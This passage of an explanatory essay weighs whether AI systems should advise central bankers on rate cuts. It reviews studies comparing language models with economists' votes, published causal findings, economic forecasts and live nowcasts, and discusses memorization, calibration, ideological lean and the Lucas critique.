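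Officials can question an AI adviser for as long as they like, overrule it by voting the other way, or stop using it. If they stop, the AI loses nothing, and its developer may lose only a customer. As long as the AI only advises, the officials who vote remain responsible. This safeguard weakens if they always follow the AI and defend each decision by citing its record. A government could replace them, but the new officials might consult the same system.

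Much of the same complaint applies to independent central banks. The Fed has missed its 2% inflation target for more than five years, as IndustryWeek noted, and voters have no direct way to remove its governors. Even the president has limited power to remove them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Fed governor Lisa Cook to stay in her post while she fights President Trump's attempt to fire her, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*. On the same day, it expanded his power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026).

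The administration accuses Cook of making false statements on mortgage applications, which her lawyers dispute. This accusation isn't about her economic judgment either. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reported in November that a committee Trump had set up would hold a closed hearing on 14 December.

Governments protect central bankers from dismissal so that they can make unpopular decisions. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook voted to raise interest rates six days before the 2022 midterm elections. Anyone who accepts this arrangement can't object to an AI adviser merely because voters can't dismiss it.

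Central bankers are still more accountable than an AI would be. They vote under their own names, their chair takes questions from journalists, and Congress can change the law that sets their goals. Lack of accountability is therefore a strong argument against giving an AI a vote on interest rates, but a much weaker one against letting it advise the people who vote.

### What a better adviser can still improve

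Even if these arguments are right, a more skilled adviser could improve most of a recommendation. Once the bank has chosen its measures of inflation and unemployment, the adviser can assess and forecast them more accurately. If the bank specifies what it will do after a cut, the adviser can also estimate the cut's effect better, though not exactly, because nobody can know everyone's plans and people may change them in response to the policy. The adviser can work out what each choice of weighting implies, but greater skill doesn't entitle it to make that choice.

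An AI could therefore make its advice conditional. With the forecasts above, it would tell the bank to cut rates if the bank gives unemployment a weight of more than 0.85, and to hold if the weight is lower. Economists who still wanted to hold would then have to say whether they disputed the forecasts or preferred a lower weight.

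## How AI answers compare with economists' judgments

Researchers have put the same questions to AI systems and economists to find out how far they disagree. Some compare the AI's answers with economists' votes, and others check its predictions against the results of published studies. Votes cover many more policy questions than study results do, but a comparison with votes can't show that a model is better than economists, because it treats the economists' opinions as the right answers.

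### Fifteen models and the Clark Center's questions

Gürdal and Torul tested one older and two newer language models from each of five companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They put 885 Clark Center questions to each model and compared its answers with the panellists'. They prompted each model to answer as an expert academic economist, using the panel's five answer options and ten-point confidence scale, and to explain its choice in one or two sentences.

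Every model received the same prompt, so it is unclear how much different wording would change the answers. The researchers also left optional extended reasoning off, so most models answered without first working through the question at length. Two DeepSeek models reason this way by default, and both finished in the bottom four, so it isn't obvious that more reasoning would have helped the others.

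A model's score was the share of questions on which it chose the panel's most common answer. Scores ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Individual economists gave their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models were more conventional than a typical panellist. They were not necessarily more accurate, because economists who answer a poll are trying to be right rather than to predict their colleagues' answers.

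Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-4o beat the later GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 scored almost 14 points below Grok 4.

The models also avoided emphatic answers. Economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of responses and the models in 0.1%, so the models almost always missed when "strongly agree" was the panel's most common answer. If answers one step from the panel's most common answer also count, the scores rise to between 78% for Grok 4.1 and 96.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But this favors hedging, because "uncertain" is one step from both "agree" and "disagree". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" for about a third of the questions. Grok 4.1 almost never did, and it chose "disagree" for 44% of questions, compared with 12% of economists' responses.

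All 15 models matched economists less well on questions about what someone should do than on questions about what is true. The gap ranged from 2.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. Gürdal and Torul sorted the questions by searching for keywords, a crude method because a question containing "should" may depend mostly on facts. Even so, a question such as "Should the Fed cut its rate?" belongs to the group on which the models did worse.

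### Contested questions and recent questions

The models matched the panel less often on questions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul found that economists' greater disagreement on recent questions explains this better than the smaller amount of training data about recent events.

Error here is the number of steps between a model's answer and the panel's most common one, averaged over the 15 models. With no other factors considered, it rose by about 0.007 steps with each later year. Controlling for the spread of the economists' votes and the number of economists who were uncertain shrank the effect of the year by about 74%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. The spread of votes mattered much more. When its standard deviation was one step larger, the models' error was about 0.43 steps larger.

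The way agreement is measured produces part of this result. Suppose 40% of a panel agree with a statement, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree. "Agree" then counts as the correct answer, but a panellist chosen at random would be "wrong" 60% of the time. A model exactly as good as a typical panellist would also score worse on such questions. The finding therefore doesn't show that models reason worse than economists about hard questions, but it does show that a high score on settled questions, such as textbook trade theory, is a poor guide to how closely a model will match economists on a disputed rate cut.

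The Clark Center publishes the votes, so models may also have memorised them. To test this, Gürdal and Torul compared a model's errors on questions from just before and just after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the model had been recalling published votes, its error should rise sharply at that date. They could run this test on only two older models, because too few questions had appeared since the newer models' cutoffs.

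For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error jumped by 0.213 steps. If nothing had changed, a jump at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. For Claude 3 Haiku, the estimated change of −0.053 steps was well within the range of chance. Claude 3 Haiku may still have answered new questions less well than old ones, because a noisy estimate can hide a moderate change. The questions asked after the cutoff may also have been harder for other reasons.

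The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. GPT-6 Astra and Fable came later, and nobody seems to have published a replication that includes them.

### Whether the models know when they are wrong

An official who can't check an AI's answer might look at how confident the AI is. This helps only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In this study, "right" again means matching the panel's most common answer.

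To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each model's answers into groups by stated confidence. They took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 80% confidence, of which 48 (80%) match, and another 40 with 90% confidence, of which 24 (60%) match. The gap between confidence and match rate is 0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

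| | Match rate | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 67.4% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 64.9% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 80.4% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 84.8% | 0.206 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | 57.8% | 0.218 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 84.1% | 0.391 |

Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists. But the economists' average confidence was only 5.4 points above their match rate, and every model except GPT-5.2 had a larger gap. The two measures give different rankings because the economists were too confident in some groups and not confident enough in others, which cancels out in a simple average but not in the calibration error.

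The benchmark is also unfair to the economists, because it counts an economist who confidently and correctly rejects the majority view as badly calibrated. Economists who reported the highest confidence were less likely to match the majority than those who reported moderate confidence, perhaps because people who dissent tend to be sure of their reasons.

The models' good average comes mostly from settled questions. On the third of questions that divided economists most, some models were still more likely to match the panel when they were more confident. Each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale went with a match rate about 16 percentage points higher for Grok 4 and about 7 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the difference was close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Grok 4.1 hardly lowered its confidence when economists were divided. On some topics, particularly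 in finance and macroeconomics, the 15 models together matched the panel less than 40% of the time but remained confident.

If an AI gives 80% confidence that a central bank should make a disputed rate cut, the bank shouldn't read this as an 80% chance of being right unless it has checked how well that model's confidence has matched its accuracy on contested questions before.

### Agreement as a benchmark

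Suppose the panel's most common answer is correct on 80 questions out of 100. A model scored on agreement with that answer would get 80 if it were always correct and 100 if it always repeated the panel. It would lose a point each time it corrected the panel's mistake. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this problem. It is worst on the contested questions where people would most like to know which side to believe.

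Their results therefore don't help in choosing between the AI and the economists in the example. They are more useful for estimating what economists think when no poll is available. Cowen defended o1 on similar grounds, as a reflection of what the profession believes. The scores are respectable for that purpose but not high enough to replace a poll, since the best model missed the panel's most common answer on more than a third of the questions.

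The study also adds to the evidence that AI models share mistakes. Two models gave the same answer to a question 69.4% of the time on average, while two economists did so 39.1% of the time. Some of this difference arises because the models avoid "strongly agree", which leaves them fewer ways to differ. But the models' answers were also more closely correlated, at 0.65 on average compared with 0.37 for the economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often (69.2%) as models from the same company (70.8%). A bank that consulted three AI models would probably get less varied answers than it would from three economists.

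### Predicting the results of published studies

A benchmark that doesn't depend on votes gives a model the chance to outperform economists. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) presents one, built from 10,490 findings in 2,595 papers. These were working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, that leading economics and finance journals later published. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and the direction of the effect, which is positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant according to the paper's preferred estimate.

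A language model read each paper three times to extract its findings, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two readings. Three other models then checked the findings against the papers. Three economics professors reviewed a sample of 206 findings and approved 87% of those that had passed the automated check.

The benchmark sets three tasks:

- Task 1 describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, and asks for the direction of the effect.
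- Task 2 asks the same thing but first gives the result of a related study from another setting. In one example, the model learns how a higher subsidy affected insurance take-up in a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province, and then has to predict the effect on a subsidised insurance exchange elsewhere.
- Task 3 is the same as Task 2, except that the researchers have falsified the result of the related study and do not tell the model.

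Task 2 resembles what a central bank does when it uses evidence from one country or decade to judge a rate cut in another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.6% of these questions right. The average for all 19 models was about 75%, only slightly above the 70% they would have scored by copying the result of the related study.

The harder cases were the 124 of 415 questions where the two studies had different results. The average model got 55.8% of these right without seeing the related study, but only 44.3% after seeing it. Unrelated studies lowered accuracy less, so the drop came mainly from models treating a relevant finding as if it applied everywhere, not from the extra text. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did far better than average, with 80.6%, so developers may be able to fix this weakness.

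Averaged over the tasks, the models were right on only 19% of questions where the study had found no significant effect, compared with 78% where the effect was positive. They also rarely indicated that they lacked information. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and added "unknown" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance ones. If a central bank used such a model as an adviser, the model would be too likely to predict that a quarter-point cut will have a clear effect.

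Memorising the papers doesn't seem to explain the scores. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, could on average name the title, an author and the journal for 23% of a sample of findings, but they weren't reliably more or less likely to answer correctly when they recognised the paper. On 101 questions about papers issued after August 2025, closed models scored about 5 points lower than on the main set, while open models, which anyone can download, scored 1 point higher. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough check.

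The researchers also tested whether extended reasoning helps, which the Clark Center comparison had left open. They gave GPT-5 and Claude models samples of 100 questions. Raising the reasoning effort from minimal to low improved GPT-5's answers when the related study was misleading. Raising it further brought no consistent gain and lowered accuracy on Task 3 by about 10 points on average.

EconCausal takes its answers from published studies, which can be wrong, and journals may prefer some results to others. The benchmark also tests only the direction of an effect. In the example, the AI and the economists may well agree that a cut would lower unemployment and raise inflation, but disagree about how much and how soon. A perfect score on EconCausal would not show which of them was right.

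### Three economists on the same questions

Lee and colleagues also had three economists each answer ten of the questions per task, using the same instructions as the models.

| | Economists | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| Task 1, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| Task 2 | 70.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| Task 2, where the studies differ | 47.2% | 36.3% | 22.6% |
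| Task 3 | 23.3% | 50.3% | 39.0% |

The sample is far too small for these figures to show that AI is already as good as economists or better. The economists got 21 of 30 answers right on Task 2. Even if all 30 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, so the near tie with the closed models is compatible with a large lead for either side. The answers weren't fully independent, since all three economists answered the same five questions in each task.

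The gap is bigger on Task 3, where the economists gave 7 correct answers out of 30, about what random guessing among the four options would produce. On the questions that all three economists answered, they agreed only a third of the time. They may have believed the supplied result, as people normally believe a colleague's published result. The closed models may have been better at detecting that the result was implausible, or they may have relied on other material on the question in their training data.

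The three economists were also not a neutral sample of the profession, because they had checked the dataset eight months earlier and two of them had co-written the paper. Many of the questions fell outside their fields, whereas a central bank would ask a specialist, who could read the relevant studies before answering. Lee and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory and say it does not establish a general ranking of people and models.

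### Left-leaning or market-oriented

An adviser can be accurate on average and still favor one side. Studies of which side AI models favor on economic policy appear to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things.

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used a conjoint experiment, a political science method in which researchers vary several features of a choice at once to see which ones matter. A model played a minister or central bank governor and rated a policy from 0 to 100. Each scenario included forecasts for growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, financial stability and the environment, each either high or low. Five policies and 128 combinations of forecasts made 640 scenarios, and GPT-4o mini answered each one 100 times.

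When the model played a central bank governor voting on an interest-rate decision, the forecasts changed its rating by these amounts:

| Forecast | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Greater risk of bank stress | −18.1 |
| Higher unemployment | −17.5 |
| More pollution and carbon emissions | −15.9 |
| Higher inequality | −14.0 |
| Inflation of 5% instead of about 2% | −12.9 |
| Public debt of 90% of GDP instead of under 60% | −9.6 |
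| Faster growth | −0.5 |

Inflation mattered about twice as much for this policy as for the others, where its effect was 5 to 6 points. Chupilkin also gave the government spending scenario to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 3.5 models, and all of them responded most strongly to unemployment. Chupilkin concludes that the models are left of centre because they give more weight to jobs, inequality and the environment than to growth, debt and inflation.

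The ranking depends partly on how much each outcome varied across the scenarios. Growth was always above the baseline forecast, by half a point when it was "low" and two points when it was "high", while inequality ranged from a clear fall to a clear rise. A model that weighed both fairly could have reacted more to inequality for that reason alone. No economists rated the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show that the models lean further left than economists do.

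Gürdal and Torul compared the models with real economists and found a small tilt toward the more market-oriented ones. American economists sometimes call the more market-oriented tradition "freshwater", after universities near the Great Lakes such as Chicago, and the more interventionist one "saltwater", after coastal universities such as Harvard. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one. The freshwater figure was higher in 10 of the 15 models. GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference.

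A two-point gap could simply reflect how often each group of economists answers "strongly agree". The models almost never give that answer, so they will more closely match whichever group uses it less.

The explanations that the models gave for their votes pointed the other way. To place each explanation on the scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample explanation for each of the five answers. They then calculated how similar the model's explanation was to each sample, and turned the similarities into weights that add up to one:

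weight on answer k = exp(sₖ ÷ 0.01) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ ÷ 0.01)

Here sₖ is the similarity to the sample for answer k, and the sum covers all five samples. Dividing by 0.01 makes the method very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.81 to the "strongly agree" sample and 0.80 to the "agree" sample, the method gives "strongly agree" 2.7 times as much weight as "agree". A difference that small might reflect writing style, though the researchers report that moderate changes to the 0.01 did not affect their main findings.

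Claude also wrote answers in the style of three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and the more market-oriented John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 questions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave explanations closer to the simulated Acemoglu's answers. This is weaker evidence than the votes because the real economists might have answered differently.

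The conjoint experiment and the vote comparison can both be right because they mostly measured different things. Chupilkin gave the models forecasts and asked for a verdict, so the experiment measured how they weigh one goal against another. Most of the Clark Center questions are about what is true. A model could put a lot of weight on jobs while sharing Chicago economists' beliefs about what tariffs or rent controls do. Chupilkin also judged the models against an ordinary idea of the political centre, while Gürdal and Torul compared them with other economists. The studies mostly tested different generations of models, though both included GPT-4o, one of the two models whose explanations were closest to the simulated Acemoglu.

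*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looked for ideological bias in factual predictions. It used 1,056 EconCausal findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. If the minimum wage rose, for example, supporters of intervention would expect employment to hold steady, while supporters of free markets would expect less hiring. Language models sorted the findings, and two economics professors accepted over 90% of the sample they checked.

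Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the published result was the one supporters of intervention would expect. Closed models averaged 72.5% accuracy in those cases and 64.1% otherwise. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 points, and was only 1 point in trade.

This may be less of a bias than it looks. Of the published results that matched one side's expectation, 57.7% favoured intervention. The share was only slightly higher, at 59.5%, among the models' predictions that matched either side's. A forecaster who has learned that one kind of result is more common will be more accurate when that result occurs, even without a political preference. If published research leans one way, the models and the economists who read the same journals have probably both picked up that lean.

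The lean also seems to be changing. The most recent models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to do slightly better on results that favour markets. Sonnet 4.6 also had the clearest freshwater tilt in the Clark Center comparison. A bank that wanted to correct for an AI's lean would have to measure it again for each new model.

### Estimates from the same data

All these studies test short answers. AI agents, which can write and run their own code, can also do an economist's slower work of estimating an effect from data. Serafin Grundl had agents and human economists do the same estimation tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). The two groups' median estimates were generally similar. The agents differed a good deal from one another, but extreme estimates were more common among the economists.

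Grundl also had AI models review the work, and they ranked all three AI systems above the human researchers. AI reviewers may prefer work that resembles their own, so this ranking deserves little weight until human reviewers repeat the exercise. The similar medians are better evidence, but they show only that the agents and economists agreed, and both could be wrong.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) examines why 150 agents running on two Claude models reached different answers from the same New York Stock Exchange data. For each hypothesis, a single choice about method explained up to 95% of the variation between the agents' estimates. For example, some agents estimated the trend in a market measure based on autocorrelation, which is roughly the tendency of one price movement to predict the next. Those that used only the strength of the relationship got a median trend of +1.6% a year,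 while those that also kept its direction got −0.6%. Human researchers face similar choices and also disagree widely, but they considered some options that none of the agents did.

If a central bank asked one AI agent to estimate the effect of a rate cut, it would get one of many defensible answers and might not know which analytical choice had produced it. The bank could easily have AI run the analysis a hundred times, and its economists could then examine the choice on which the result depends.

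## How AI performs at forecasting and at choosing policy

Unlike comparisons with economists' votes, forecasts can show whether an AI is more accurate than economists. To be worth consulting, an AI only has to forecast better than economists, who have forecast poorly on some questions.

### How well economists forecast

Economists rarely see recessions coming. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared economic growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions. By April of the year before, the private-sector consensus had predicted only five of them (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would be different from other years, but they badly underestimated the depth of the recession until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were nearly identical to private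 ones. Both also missed strong booms, so forecasters seem slow to revise their views in either direction, not just reluctant to announce bad news.

Forecasters still do poorly when they predict downturns at shorter notice. BNN Bloomberg also describes a count by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that the International Monetary Fund's spring forecasts projected fewer than a quarter of the downturns that occurred in the same year. A column on VoxEU reports that forecasters were failing to predict recessions before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the failure persists under a more precise definition of recession.

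An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this failure. The data cover 63 countries over 23 years, or about 1,450 country-years, and roughly one in ten of those had a recession. Someone who always predicted "no recession" would be right about 89% of the time but would never warn of one. A bank that tests an AI on recessions should count how many it predicted and how many false alarms it raised.

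Economists have also made large errors on inflation. During 2021, Federal Reserve officials described the rise in US inflation as transitory. That December, the median Fed policymaker projected inflation of 2.6% for 2022, but it was more than 5%. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) calculated in *Prompting for Policy* that, between 2013 and 2023, the survey's median forecast of euro-area inflation missed by an average of one percentage point for the next year and 0.19 points for the current year.

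The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar weaknesses outside macroeconomics. He asked 284 experts to predict political and economic events over about two decades, and reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that they did worse on average than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. His later forecasting tournaments identified a small group of people, many of them not specialists, who did much better. These results leave plenty of room for an AI to improve on the typical expert, but they also suggest comparing it with simple rules and the best human forecasters.

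### Forecasting or remembering

Testing an AI on the same past years may not allow a fair comparison with this record, because the AI's training data may already contain the outcomes. For example, a model asked to forecast US unemployment for October 2009 as if it were January 2008 might answer 10%. That is the correct figure, but the model may have memorized it.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how much a model remembers. According to *Unforgettable*, CXO Advisory's summary of the study, the researchers used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and figures from December 1989 to February 2025. For periods before the cutoff, the model accurately recalled economic statistics, stock index levels, share prices and the dates of Wall Street Journal headlines, often giving the exact value.

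The researchers then tried to stop it by telling the model to ignore everything after a given date and by masking identifying details in the text it read, but neither method worked. A model can often work out the masked details from the remaining clues, much as a reader who knows about the 2008 crisis would recognise an account of it with the names and dates removed.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a model's forecasting ability on periods that its training data cover. A correct answer about 2009 is likely whether the model can forecast or has memorized the outcome. In the odds used earlier for weighing advice, the ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, so the answer is hardly evidence of either. A model that fails to recite the figure when asked may still draw on other information about the period from its training data. The training-cutoff test on the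 Clark Center questions was meant to address the same problem.

Newer models may be better at following an instruction to ignore later events. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and predict their answers to a survey question about optimism. For the early 2020 survey, the researchers told the model to use no information from after 14 February. The optimism it predicted did not fall, although the pandemic was about to cause a global collapse. This is weak evidence because it comes from one quarter, and because the researchers also told the model to treat each executive's earlier answers as a strong guide, which would have kept its predictions near their previous level.

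Memorization is less likely to explain the study's main results, because nobody had published the executives' individual answers. But the study measured how well the model predicts what executives say about the economy, so a model could score perfectly and still forecast the economy badly if the executives were wrong.

### Models that cannot know the outcome

Researchers can also prevent a model from remembering outcomes by training it only on text published up to a given date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2007, for example, has no record of the recession that followed. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of this kind with up to 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They approach the language ability of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, but remain much weaker than the leading models that anyone can download. Their forecasts are therefore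 a fair test of their ability, but they are too weak for any central bank to choose as an adviser.

Such models are more useful for measuring what stronger ones remember. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a past date and asked about economic growth. They scored the answers by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong period above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that couldn't have known the outcome still scored up to 0.64, because they had general expectations about particular dates and eras.

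A modern model that scores 0.64 on this test may therefore have memorized none of the outcomes, and comparing its score with guessing would wrongly suggest that it had. The fair comparison is with a model that has no memory of the outcomes and answers the same questions. By that standard, most of the modern models had memorized which years had strong growth.

The cleanest way to test an AI's forecasting is to record its forecasts before the outcomes occur. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) requires that nothing from a test of prediction has leaked into the AI's training data, and forecasts recorded in advance meet that condition. But researchers then have to wait for the results.

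### A simulated panel of forecasters

Iadisernia and Camassa's study of the ECB survey shows how much the results depend on the dates. They had GPT-4o take part in 50 rounds of the survey, from early 2013 to the second quarter of 2025. For each round they gave it the date, the ECB's latest press release and recent economic figures. They also gave it one of 2,368 personas, such as an economist who studies how closely the euro area's business cycle follows that of the United States.

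The researchers compared the median AI forecast with the median human one. The figures below are average errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | AI, 2013–2023 | Human panel, 2013–2023 | AI, 2024–2025 | Human panel, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Growth, current year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
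| Growth, next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The AI was about as accurate as the professionals, but the 2013–2023 columns cover years in its training data. It doesn't seem to have just recited the outcomes, since it missed the next year's inflation by almost a percentage point. It may instead have stayed close to the human forecasts, which the ECB publishes, and the prompt appears to have included medians from earlier rounds. An AI that repeated the last survey with small changes would appear about as accurate as the panel without adding any information.

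Only the 2024–2025 columns test real forecasting, and they cover six rounds. Iadisernia and Camassa report that the differences between AI and human forecasts in those rounds are significant at the 1% level. Six rounds alone can't support this, because a fair coin comes up heads six times in a row 1.6% of the time. The significance presumably comes from counting each persona as a separate forecaster.

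The 2,368 simulated economists gave such similar forecasts that a bank consulting all of them would in effect be consulting one. In the typical round, the standard deviation of their forecasts for the next year's inflation was 0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. When the researchers left the personas out, average accuracy changed by about 0.01 points, which could easily be chance.

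This matters because central banks treat disagreement among forecasters as a sign of uncertainty. If half the panel expects inflation of 2% and half expects 3%, the bank has a reason for caution that an average of 2.5% would hide. Graham and colleagues came closer to a realistic spread, with simulated executives who varied about 75% as much as the real ones in the average quarter. But this figure was 90% for executives whose earlier answers the prompt included and only 26% for those answering for the first time, so most of the variety came from the human answers.

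### Live tests against the professionals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* by running a live contest with only economic questions. Four language models with web search estimated sixteen US statistics, including inflation, unemployment, economic growth and home sales, before their official release. Economists call such an estimate of the current or just-completed period a "nowcast". The models updated their nowcasts hourly, and the official figures came out between December 2025 and May 2026.

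The main benchmark was the consensus forecast of professional economists, which the financial data company Bloomberg collects in the week before each release. The benchmarks also included nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks and a simple statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own past.

To combine sixteen different statistics in one score, Zhao and colleagues used the stock market. Share prices react when a published figure differs from the consensus, and they react more to some statistics than to others. From historical data, the researchers estimated how much each kind of surprise moves the market. They then used each model's nowcast to predict the market's move around the release:

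score = (C − M) ÷ (C + M)

Here M is the sum of the model's squared errors in predicting these moves. C is the same sum for the consensus, which by definition implies no surprise and so no move. A score of zero means the model did as well as the consensus. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that share prices fall by 0.4% after one release. If the model's nowcast implied a fall of 0.1%, M is 0.3² = 0.09 and C is 0.4² = 0.16, which gives a score of 0.28. If it implied a rise of 0.1%, M is 0.5² = 0.25 and the score is −0.22.

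GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba did somewhat worse than the consensus but better than extrapolation. The smaller Alibaba model did no better than extrapolation.

A tie is a respectable result because the consensus is very hard to beat. The researchers also tested whether the models were copying published forecasts and found no evidence of it. But the test covered only sixteen statistics over five months, or about 80 releases at most, and share prices are a noisy way to judge forecasts. The score also gives most weight to the statistics that matter to investors, which may not be the ones a central bank most needs.

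Although the models did worse than the consensus on average, they beat it on production and housing, perhaps because related figures appear often and frequent updating helps. They roughly matched it on the labour market. All but GPT-5 did clearly worse on spending and inflation, and two inflation measures plus retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. Inflation is one of the two statistics that the bank most needs to get right when deciding on a rate cut.

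In a second test, which gave similar results, the researchers simulated betting one dollar every hour on each model's latest nowcast at prediction-market prices. Three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast on economic growth, and the best model beat the Chicago Fed's on unemployment. On consumer price inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four. These results covered only two months, and the number of bets makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the 1,423 bets on GPT-5's nowcasts in one window for economic growth all depended on the same published figure.

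The hourly record lets economists see what a model reacted to. In early April 2026, GPT-5's nowcast of March inflation was about 2.7%. On 8 April it jumped to about 3%, close to the figure later published. That day a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and minutes of a Fed meeting mentioned risks of higher inflation. A bank's economists could check whether such news justified the change.

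In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, both alone and as a team in which one copy did the research and another checked it. Alone it scored −0.080, while the team scored +0.020. The actual surprises averaged 0.62 times the size of a typical past surprise. On the same scale, Claude alone predicted surprises of 0.97 on average and got their direction right 38% of the time. The team predicted surprises of 0.26 on average and got the direction right 54% of the time. Predicting large departures from the consensus hurt the model because it was wrong too often about their direction.

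All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but these are some of the best available results on AI economic forecasting because the models could not have had access to the answers. The results measure how well the models estimate the current state of the economy, which is the first part of the advice to cut rates. A nowcast looks at most a few months past the latest official figure, whereas a rate decision depends on inflation and unemployment a year or more ahead. For forecasts that far ahead, the ECB study provides much weaker evidence because it includes only a few rounds after the training cutoff.

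### Why a good forecaster can give bad advice

A forecaster can usually assume that the central bank will behave much as it has before, but an adviser has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that past patterns may not hold after such a change. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to AI systems as much as to the statistical models he had in mind.

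The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment in some country follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than firms and workers expected, wages lag, so hiring gets cheaper and unemployment falls. For thirty years the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation, and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 4% in years when inflation happens to be 4%, and 6% in years when it happens to be 0%.

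An AI that learns from these thirty years will find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a point less unemployment. Its forecasts will be excellent. When the bank asks how to keep unemployment at 4%, the AI will advise it to keep inflation at 4%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year with high inflation | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Past year with low inflation | 0% | 2% | 6% |
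| First year of the new policy | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Later years of the new policy | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| First year back at 2% inflation | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The policy works at first. Then workers notice that prices keep rising by 4% and ask for matching pay rises, and unemployment returns to 5%. The country now has twice the inflation and no extra jobs. If the bank goes back to 2% inflation before people expect it to, unemployment rises to 6% for a while. Nothing in the AI's thirty good years showed this risk, because expectations had never moved during that time.

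A quarter-point cut is a much smaller step than a new inflation target. The bank has made many such cuts before, so people's expectations may hardly change, and past data should be a fair guide. But an adviser that only recommends what the bank has always done is the least useful kind. The critique has more force if the AI recommends something unusual, such as a promise to keep rates low for five years.

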